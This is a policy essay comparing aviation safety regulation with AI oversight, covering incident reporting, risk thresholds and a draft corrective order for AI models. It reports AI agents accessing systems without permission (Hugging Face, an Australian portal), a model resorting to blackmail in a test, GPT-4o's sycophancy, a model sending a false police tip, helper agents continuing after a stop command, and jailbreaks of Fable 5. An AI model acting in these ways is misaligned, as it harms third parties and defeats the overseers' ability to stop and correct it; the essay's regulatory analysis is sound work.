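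The federal accord of September 2026 does not fill the gap either. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on the 29th. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If the auditors found a dangerous fault, they would have no authority to report it to.

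### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he has probably seen the letters.

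According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but a cash.ch wire report, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, says they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies' systems during tests.

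The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier also told reporters on September 11 that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Mätzler's article of December 2 discusses the information requests as the start of enforcement. There is no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93.

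Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, and the FAA often takes longer to issue a single directive. But the Commission compares less well with aviation regulators on urgent faults. EASA ordered the A320 software change 29 days after the JetBlue upset. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July, and nearly five months later the Commission's public response consists of questions and a warning. This is partly because the attack came from a test rather than a product on sale, and happened before the Commission's powers took effect. OpenAI also took steps of its own in the meantime.

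### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no law that requires frontier developers to report incidents or allows an official to order a change to a model. In the King's Speech of 2024, the government promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems. Its AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill a week later. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

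China regulates generative AI more directly, though mainly to control content. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of services to the public to stop generating illegal content when they find it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to correct problems by a deadline and can suspend its service if it refuses. This power is closer in form to an airworthiness directive than anything in American law. But the state can also use it against political answers it dislikes, and has published no measure of risk that would distinguish those orders from safety orders.

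The table compares these regimes with the aviation rules described earlier.

| Regime | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Who judges the danger | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Manufacturers, on listed faults and defects that could cause them | 24 hours after determining that a fault is reportable | The FAA, against numerical guidelines | The FAA, by a directive that binds every operator |
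| EU aviation | Manufacturers, on faults that have caused or may cause an unsafe condition | 72 hours after identifying the possible unsafe condition | EASA | EASA, by a directive that binds every operator |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, on serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | The developer, then the Commission if it evaluates the model | The Commission, by a request to the developer that fines enforce, or by urgent interim measures |
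| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, on critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, on safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | The developer | Nobody |
| White House accord | No legal duty | None | The company, its auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
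| United Kingdom | No AI-specific duty | None | The developer | Nobody |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public services, on illegal content | Promptly | The regulator | The regulator, which can also suspend the service |

### An incident that took months to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that does computer tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on September 10, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did and 72 to 101 days after the event.

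An aircraft manufacturer that learned of a reportable fault on August 31 would have had until September 1 to tell the FAA, or until September 3 to tell EASA. If the episode was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due under the Code five days after it learned that its model was involved, so by September 5 at the latest. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because opening files did not injure anyone.

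Even the Code would not have helped Australia much, because its reports go to the AI Office and national authorities within the EU. In aviation, Annex 8 obliges the country that oversees a design to pass safety information to every country that has registered the aircraft. No treaty obliges a regulator that supervises OpenAI to do the same for Australia, so the company had to decide for itself whether and when to tell the government whose files its agent had opened.

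Stricter deadlines would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI discovered the event. OpenAI discovered it at least a month after it happened, and every one of these deadlines, including the FAA's, starts when the company knows. Airlines find hidden cracks because their maintenance programs require mechanics to look for them at fixed intervals. Requiring developers to review their agents' activity logs on a schedule would probably have revealed the episode sooner than any change to the reporting deadline.

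### What developers do unasked

Before any of these laws took effect, the large developers had adopted their own safety practices. The oldest is the safety framework, a document in which a company describes the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply when a model acquires them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a template that includes independent outside assessments, reporting deadlines that depend on the severity of an incident, and a review at least once a year.

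Like a manufacturer's service bulletins, safety frameworks contain specific technical advice from the people who know the product best, and the company can change them when it likes. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. Large developers in California must publish one, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they fail to follow it. They may still change it, as long as they publish the new version with their reasons.

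Developers also publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran before release and the results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers learn more from this than from a typical airworthiness directive, which seldom includes risk figures. But the company itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. A system card also describes a model at the time of release, so it is closer to the paperwork for a type certificate than to a record of service.

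Reports on misuse are closer to service data. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups that have used their models, and on the accounts they closed in response. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations, which it had detected in mid-September. The attackers, who Anthropic believed were backed by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to do most of the work. Such reports help other developers recognize the same methods, but each company selects the cases, so nobody can use them to calculate how often misuse occurs. NASA's anonymous pilot reports have the same limitation.

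Developers have recently begun to let outsiders investigate incidents. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. Without that report, the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. METR had access because OpenAI agreed to it, whereas the NTSB can compel a manufacturer to hand over evidence.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed going further by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see problems that a company has not yet recognized as incidents, and would have less need to wait for a report.

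Oversight of AI models could fail as it did at Southwest Airlines, where the FAA supervisor became too close to the company. The two inspectors who objected were able to take their complaint to Congress. An AI evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill will have a harder time objecting, unless its agreement with the developer lets it report to a regulator without the developer's consent.

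## Can incident reporting, fleet monitoring and risk thresholds work for AI models?

Reporting and monitoring can work for AI faults that occur often and do limited damage each time. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces evidence faster than any fleet of aircraft. The FAA's risk formula is harder to apply to AI, because one of its inputs is unknown for chatbots and because people do not misuse a model at a steady rate. For disasters that have never happened, the formula's result depends almost entirely on the analyst's guesses.

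### Who wants to borrow from aviation

Incident reporting for AI predates ChatGPT. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures inspired by aviation's records. The database then held more than 1,000 reports. McGregor argued that companies repeat each other's mistakes because they have no shared record of them.

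*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives developers a framework for repairing failures, covering preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Possible corrections range from restricting individual users to removing a feature or shutting the model down. The paper also discusses why a company might hesitate to make them, including the harm to its own business. A later report from the same research group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need to set thresholds for these steps.

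*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead this monitoring. Companies have little incentive to publish what they know about use, and the civil society groups that now do most of the monitoring have limited capacity. The paper recommends that governments request specific data, link different kinds of it, and connect the results to particular safety measures. The FAA's ASIAS program is an attempt to do the first two for airlines.

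Proposals differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report, arguing that frontier AI is as critical to national security as civilian nuclear power and aviation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a voluntary hub modeled partly on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also recommends a safety board to investigate the root causes of significant incidents.

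Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine US industries and found that a single system rarely achieves both learning and accountability. A company has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They propose several systems, each with one purpose, much as US aviation has mandatory reports to the FAA and voluntary ones to NASA.

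In August 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report certain incidents involving AI agents, and government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

One objection to the aviation model is that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no investigators behind them, as *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out. The objection is serious because an NTSB report is useful mainly because of the months of specialist work that go into it, and a news story about a chatbot rarely establishes why the chatbot failed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, is more favorable to the comparison but accepts that no earlier technology offers a complete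 template. It treats aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators as essential, because without it operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

### A list of reportable faults

A list for AI on the pattern of 14 CFR 21.3, the American reporting rule for aircraft manufacturers, might cover every model that the public can use, and every unreleased model that can reach outside computers. Its developer would report a fault that has led, or could lead, to one of these events:

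1. a death or serious injury to which the model's words or actions probably contributed
2. access to a computer system, account or file without permission
3. the loss, alteration or disclosure of someone's data, or the spending of money, without an instruction to do so
4. actions that continue after a person has tried to stop them, or that evade monitoring
5. use of the model to help build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack
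6. theft of the parameters of a model that the developer has not published
7. failure of a shutdown, logging or monitoring function during use

Items 2 to 4 overlap with the draft SAFE guidelines, which cover unauthorized access to third-party systems, breaches of confidential information, and agents that keep probing a target after their operator suspects they lack permission. Item 7 resembles the rule requiring airlines to report emergency slide failures, even in training.

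Published incidents show where the list works. Wei and Heim's examples include the deleted code, the scam and the blackmail described below.

| Incident | Item | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian government portal | 2 | Yes, once OpenAI knows |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test | 2 | Yes, but only because the list includes unreleased models |
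| Hackers use Claude against about 30 organizations | 5 | Yes, if the list covers deliberate misuse |
| An AI system accidentally deletes all of a company's code | 3 | Yes, but the customer knows first |
| A user takes his own life after long conversations with a chatbot | 1 | Only after the developer connects the death to the chatbot |
| Criminals use AI in a $25.6 million scam | None | No, and the developer might never hear of it |
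| A model resorts to blackmail in a test | Depends on the aim | Only if ordinary use could produce the same behavior |

The Claude case shows a problem with copying 21.3 too closely. Aircraft manufacturers do not have to report faults caused by improper use. The same exception for AI would exempt most misuse from reporting, although a model's safeguards are meant partly to prevent misuse. If a method reliably defeats those safeguards, the model has a design defect, even if only criminals would use the method.

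The words "could lead" would cover the most faults and cause the most argument. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that policy definitions mostly require actual harm, while independent databases often include near misses. California's law is a partial exception, and New York has adopted California's definition. Under the list above, a developer would have to report a reliable way past its safeguards against cyberattacks as soon as it confirmed that the method worked.

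### Who reports, and who sorts the reports

Aviation encourages voluntary reports by protecting the individuals who make them. In AI, the closest equivalents to these individuals are employees and outside researchers. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, written by a pilot, accepts SAFE's comparison with NASA's reporting system but notes that NASA is public and neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. The SAFE draft provides no comparable intermediary. An employee of one developer may hesitate to confide in a body run by other developers, and a researcher who criticizes them all has even more reason to hesitate.

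*Beyond Training* draws on the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis for the idea of separating reporting from liability. In aviation, that separation is limited. A pilot who reports an incident to NASA may avoid a fine or suspension, but NASA's program does not protect Boeing from lawsuits by the families of crash victims. An AI scheme could likewise waive penalties for an employee who reports a mistake without reducing the company's liability to the people it harmed.

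Researchers also need a single place to report the flaws they find. Many flaws carry over from one model to another, so one discovery may concern a dozen developers. Filling in all their forms can take a day or more, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its survey of 12 reporting systems also found no guidance for researchers who may be liable regardless of intent. A single recipient, like the FAA for aircraft, could forward each report to every affected developer.

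That recipient would get millions of reports a year if every poor chatbot answer required one. The FAA once briefly required, by accident, a report on every broken part, which shows how quickly such a rule becomes absurd. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could file reports themselves. This would increase the volume, so the paper also calls for filters against spurious reports.

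Developers could report rare, serious events individually and common ones through regular statistics. Makers of airliners that fly far from airports already send the FAA monthly reliability data alongside their reports on individual faults. Using both would also help with a question that Sidhu and colleagues leave open, whether the same failure in many conversations counts as one incident or many. The developer could open one record for each fault and keep a running count of its occurrences. The regulator would then see how often each fault had occurred, and 10,000 repetitions of one would not hide another that had occurred twice.

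### One model, many versions

All copies of a hosted model have the same parameters, so a fault in one copy is in every copy. Evidence of faults also builds up quickly. If 800 million people each hold five conversations a week, a fault that occurs once in a billion conversations will appear about four times a week. A fleet of 500 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take almost 670 years to have one case of a fault that occurs once in a billion flight hours.

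But users interact with more than a model's parameters. Deployers add their own instructions, called prompts, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Developers add separate filters and change them often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an October version of its GPT-5 model with one released in August. By October, the company was also sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Billions of conversations with the August version are therefore weak evidence of the failure rate in October. An AI incident report would need to record the model version, prompt, filters and available tools, much as an aircraft's records list its modifications.

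Someone also has to notice the fault. A harmful answer is harder to spot than a cracked fitting because it looks like any other text in a log. Developers scan conversations with automatic filters, pass suspicious ones to slower checks, and periodically review logs in bulk. These methods miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. More sensitive filters would catch more, but they would also give staff more false alarms to read.

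Privacy limits how much of a model's use anyone can monitor. Airlines can remove the crew's names from flight recordings and still have useful data on hard landings. A conversation with an AI model about a divorce or an illness may reveal who wrote it even with the name removed, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover identities from data that companies have anonymized. Regulators could ask for counts and trends instead of conversations, with text released only for serious incidents. They would then depend on the developer to count accurately, as the FAA depends on Boeing. An open-weight model running on private computers may produce no central data.

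### What OpenAI's figures show

In October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known fleet statistic for a chatbot, an estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of three kinds of distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
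|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | about 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

OpenAI appears not to have published newer figures. The existing ones describe how many people arrived in a dangerous situation or developed one, which is more like counting flights through storms than counting broken parts. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

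OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can move these figures considerably, because a test for a rare condition produces many false positives. If its detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. OpenAI also says that future figures may not be comparable with these. A regulator that wanted to see a trend could require the company to run the old detector alongside the new one for a while.

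The fault here is a poor response to someone in distress. OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65 percent fewer undesired responses in difficult conversations about self-harm. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so what counts as a fault is less settled than the length of a crack in an aircraft.

An outside group has tried to turn these figures into a trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separated exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) from the harm that resulted. They used OpenAI's percentages and public data on chatbot traffic to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

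| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

A bare count of incidents would make chatbots seem to be getting more dangerous, when the danger per conversation had probably fallen. The method improves on a bare count by adjusting for use, as aviation does when it divides faults by flight hours. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent weight to falling danger with rising use, 10 percent to rising danger, and 32 percent to no clear answer.

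The absolute numbers are probably too high. The estimate puts the number of Americans using chatbots each week at 243 million by the end of 2025, more than two thirds of the population, which must count some people several times. The failure rates come from OpenAI's figures for "challenging" conversations, which OpenAI said it chose because models were likely to fail on them. It also said that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

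### Trying the FAA's formula on a chatbot

Analysts can roughly estimate the first term in TARAM's formula, the expected number of occurrences, for a chatbot's poor responses to suicidal users. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million such users a week implies about 62 million cases a year, assuming each has one conversation a week. Its updated model fell short in 9 percent of a hard set of test conversations on this subject. That rate probably overstates failures in ordinary use, but if it held there, the model would give about 5.6 million poor responses a year.

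Severity is one death per fatal outcome. The conditional probability is the chance that a poor response leads to a death that a good one would have avoided. This figure is unknown, so the table uses three possible values and compares the results with the FAA's limits of three expected deaths during a repair and a one in ten million chance of death per person per hour. It assumes that each affected user spends an hour on the conversation.

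| Chance that a poor response leads to a death | Deaths a year | Time until 3 expected deaths | Risk per hour to an affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 6 months | 9 × 10⁻⁸, just under the limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56 | 20 days | 9 × 10⁻⁷, nine times the limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 560 | 2 days | 9 × 10⁻⁶, 90 times the limit |

The answer could range from a routine repair to an emergency. Public records are only a weak check on the missing figure. After removing duplicates and general news stories from one incident database, Mengesha and colleagues found three individual American cases in 2025 involving four people. Four people harmed in 4 million bad conversations would be a rate of one in a million. That rate is too low if the press missed most cases or the 4 million is an overestimate, and too high if the chatbot did not cause the harm in some cases or if some of those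 people survived.

The same kind of number misled the FAA about the 737 MAX, when its engineers had to guess how many pilots would fail to recover. The FAA could in principle have tested pilots in a simulator, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment on suicidal users. Researchers could compare death records with chatbot use, but that would require sensitive data from users who never agreed to share it. Because these harms are too private and diffuse for incident reports to capture, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies.

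Another difference is that a chatbot can also prevent deaths, whereas an uncorrected crack in a wing cannot. Some users turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, and a good response may send them to a crisis line. A regulator that counted only the deaths after bad responses might order a restriction that left more people without help, so it ought to consider what users would do if the chatbot were restricted.

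The calculation is still useful without a final answer. Cutting the share of poor responses by two thirds cuts expected deaths by two thirds, whatever the missing probability is. The calculation also shows which study would be most valuable. A regulator could use the calculation to rank two faults in the same chatbot, but not to certify that a level of risk is acceptable.

### Why deliberate misuse breaks the calculation

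TARAM's guidelines count only deaths, so the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude would have a severity of zero, since it killed nobody as far as is known. A regulator could count money lost or records stolen instead, but the method would still fail at estimating how often such campaigns occur.

TARAM's simplest formula assumes that a part fails at a constant rate. Suppose no user in a billion conversations has found a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. The FAA's rule for faults that have never occurred would put the rate at about seven in 10 billion conversations, so we would expect fewer than one case in the next billion. But if someone then finds a trick and posts it on a forum, 10,000 people could try it by the next evening. Aircraft parts don't crack faster when someone describes a crack online. The FAA's formula for aging parts doesn't help either, because the rate depends on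 what people know and want, not on the model's age.

The probability that an attack succeeds and the severity of the harm both rise with the attacker's skill, because attackers choose the victims they are most likely to defeat and those who have the most to lose. If the developer blocks one method, some attackers will try another. Mengesha and colleagues found that attackers do not announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported. Their method could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

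Common, unskilled misuse may happen at a fairly steady rate. Thousands of fraudsters acting separately, for example, could produce a similar total each month, as card fraud does for a bank. A developer could track how many accounts it closes for fraud per million users. This would give a useful trend, though a fall might mean only that fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

The FAA handles deliberate electronic tampering with aircraft systems differently from ordinary wear. It calls this tampering "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a term that includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks. Its engineers still look for a hazard, a cause and a remedy, but only people with a need to know may see the data. Engineers elsewhere in the agency may learn only the final remedy, after cybersecurity specialists agree that it is appropriate to tell them.

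The locks that the FAA ordered for Bombardier's maintenance ports work even if no one knows how often intruders will try to use the ports. The AI counterpart would be to block a method of defeating a model's safeguards because the method works, without first estimating how many people will use it.

AI would also need restricted reports of this kind. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which others can learn from only if companies share them, from security weaknesses, which can become more dangerous when published. A report that a chatbot mishandles users in distress should be public, but one that explains how to get a chatbot's help with a pathogen should go first to the developers whose models share the flaw. Secrecy can hide a company's negligence, so a regulator would need to see both kinds of report.

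### Rare and very large disasters

Aviation regulators learn mainly from events in service, and they accept some danger while a repair is under way. Both practices are easier to defend when each accident is limited in size and earlier faults give some warning. No airplane carries more than several hundred people, so regulators using TARAM never have to assess a fault that could kill a million people at once.

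Suppose a model had a one in a million chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed a million people. That is one expected death a year, so under the FAA's limit of three expected deaths, the developer could take three years to fix it, the same time as for a fault that kills one user a year. Many people would reject that equivalence, since a society can recover from losing one person a year but perhaps not from the disaster.

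The probability would also be a guess. If a type of disaster that could kill 10,000 people had not happened in three years, the FAA's rule for unseen faults would give a rate of about 0.23 a year, or 2,300 expected deaths a year. That would take nearly every frontier model out of service. If an expert instead put the chance at one in 10 million a year, the expected deaths would be 0.001 a year and every model would stay in service. Three years without a disaster is too short a record to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

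Supporters of the aviation approach reply that regulators can act on near misses instead of waiting for a disaster, as aviation does when a crew recovers from a fault that might have caused a crash. The attack on Hugging Face might count as a near miss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for this.

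Near misses help prevent accidents only if someone takes them seriously, which Boeing failed to do with the broken MD-11 bearings. An AI developer could similarly decide that an escaped agent would never have done real damage, so the developer should not be the only judge of how serious the escape was.

Test results can provide evidence of risk before anything happens in service. For example, Anthropic's finding about how much its Mythos 5 model could help attackers covers one step between a model's answer and an attack. The finding can show that a barrier at that step is weaker than experts had thought, but calculating the overall risk would also require knowing how many attackers exist and whether they would succeed.

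A regulator could also set the formula aside for the worst cases, as the FAA does for fuel-tank ignition hazards. The corresponding rule for AI might require a correction whenever someone shows that a released model can be made to give substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction. The rule would sometimes force a developer to fix a weakness that nobody would ever have exploited. That seems reasonable when the fix is a new filter, but much harder to justify when the fix is withdrawing the model.

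## What would a binding corrective order for an AI model contain?

An order modeled on an airworthiness directive would list the faulty versions, what the developer must do and by when, and the conditions for ending the order. Developers have already corrected released models in most of the ways an order could require, from rewriting a prompt to withdrawing the model. OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an update in April 2025. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, using export law and a letter that did not describe the fault.

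### OpenAI withdraws an update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case.

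Staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. They took about 24 hours to do this to keep the service stable, so some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

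According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fault probably came from several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), although sycophancy was against its own published rules, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

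The correction took roughly two days from Sunday's finding, about as long as airlines took to carry out the A320 software order. But OpenAI judged its own fault, and its account includes no estimate of how many people were harmed.

### The US government suspends Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut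 off access for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter after about 24 hours of hurried discussion. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The head of the Commerce bureau that administers export controls later told Congress that the order had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

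Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The technique got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could yield a working cyber weapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

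Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

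Commerce let some organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Export law allowed the department to restrict access but not to order a better filter, so the government negotiated the repair while everyone went without the model. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the public lost Fable 5 for 18 days over a capability still available from Haiku 4.5.

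The corrections announced since October have been milder or have come before release. Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website after the company told it to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On November 30 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off training its next one for six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause does not help people who already use a faulty model.

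### A draft order

Suppose that version 3.2 of a hosted model can divide a job among helper agents. When a user presses "stop", the main agent stops, but a helper sometimes carries on. The developer has confirmed 42 such cases in 6 million stopped jobs, or seven per million, and in three of them the helper deleted a customer's files. Version 3.1, which has no helpers, has had no cases in 9 million stopped jobs. A regulator might issue this order:

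| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Version 3.2 and any later version with helper agents, on the developer's servers or a cloud company's, including copies that customers have trained further |
| Unsafe condition | A helper may continue after the user stops a job, and may delete data or spend money |
| First action, within 24 hours | The developer switches off helper agents or, if it cannot, returns users to version 3.1. It tells every business customer why |
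| Second action, within 14 days | The developer searches its logs for earlier cases and informs the people affected |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build helper agents from an uncorrected version into a new product |
| Equivalent measures | The developer or a customer may propose another method, and the regulator answers within two working days |
| End condition | The developer may switch helpers back on after an independent evaluator stops 3 million test jobs and no helper carries on |
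| Proof of compliance | A signed statement, records of which versions and settings were running, and a test account for the regulator |
| Expiry | The order lapses after 30 days unless the regulator has published a written finding by then |

The applicability line covers later versions because models change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At that rate, a directive that took eight months, as the FAA's rule on Lycoming connecting rods did, would be about three versions out of date if it named only one. The order therefore applies to every later version that has the fault, until a corrected version passes the test.

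The test needs 3 million jobs because the fault is rare. If a corrected version still failed once in a million jobs, it would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million without a failure (e⁻³). Passing would be good evidence that the failure rate had fallen to less than a seventh of the old rate. At a minute per job, a thousand copies running at once would finish in about two days. No manufacturer could test an aircraft repair so thoroughly, but the value of the result depends on how closely the test jobs resemble real ones.

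The order sets no deadline for the permanent repair because users are safe from this fault once the helpers are off, and the developer has a commercial reason to restore the feature. An airworthiness directive that relies on repeated inspections needs a final date for the repair because the aircraft still has its fault.

The equivalent-measures clause would let a customer keep its helpers if it could show the regulator that its own software ends every running process when someone presses "stop". The finding is the weakest part of the draft, because nobody has set a limit for AI against which to judge seven failures per million. The regulator would have to use the deleted files to argue that the rate was too high.

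### From a changed prompt to withdrawal

The draft uses a mild remedy first and keeps a return to the earlier version in reserve. A regulator has a wider range of actions available, and the two real cases give some idea of how long each takes and what users lose.

| Action | Example | Time taken | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | GPT-4o, on the Sunday night | Hours | Little, though part of the fault may remain |
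| Switch off a feature or limit use | Helper agents in the draft order | Up to 24 hours | That feature |
| Add a filter | Fable 5's new classifier | Under three weeks | Some harmless requests |
| Return to an earlier version | GPT-4o, from the Monday | About 24 hours | The newer version's improvements |
| Admit only approved users | Mythos 5, from June 26 | Two weeks after the suspension | Everyone else loses the model |
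| Withdraw the model | Fable 5, on June 12 | Hours | The whole model |

The mildest and harshest actions are both quick, while a good filter takes longer, so a regulator in a hurry will be tempted to order withdrawal. It can instead require a quick limit first and the filter later, much as the FAA orders inspections while a manufacturer designs a new part. Retraining the model may remove a fault more completely, but it is slower and can introduce a new one, which is how the GPT-4o fault arose.

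Rasser proposes a similar scale of responses, matched to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while a model that gives wrongdoers moderate help would call for narrower access and more logging. A dangerous capability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions, and an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Fable 5 belonged at the bottom of this scale by Anthropic's account and near the top by Sacks's, so the scale helps only if someone reliable decides which account is right.

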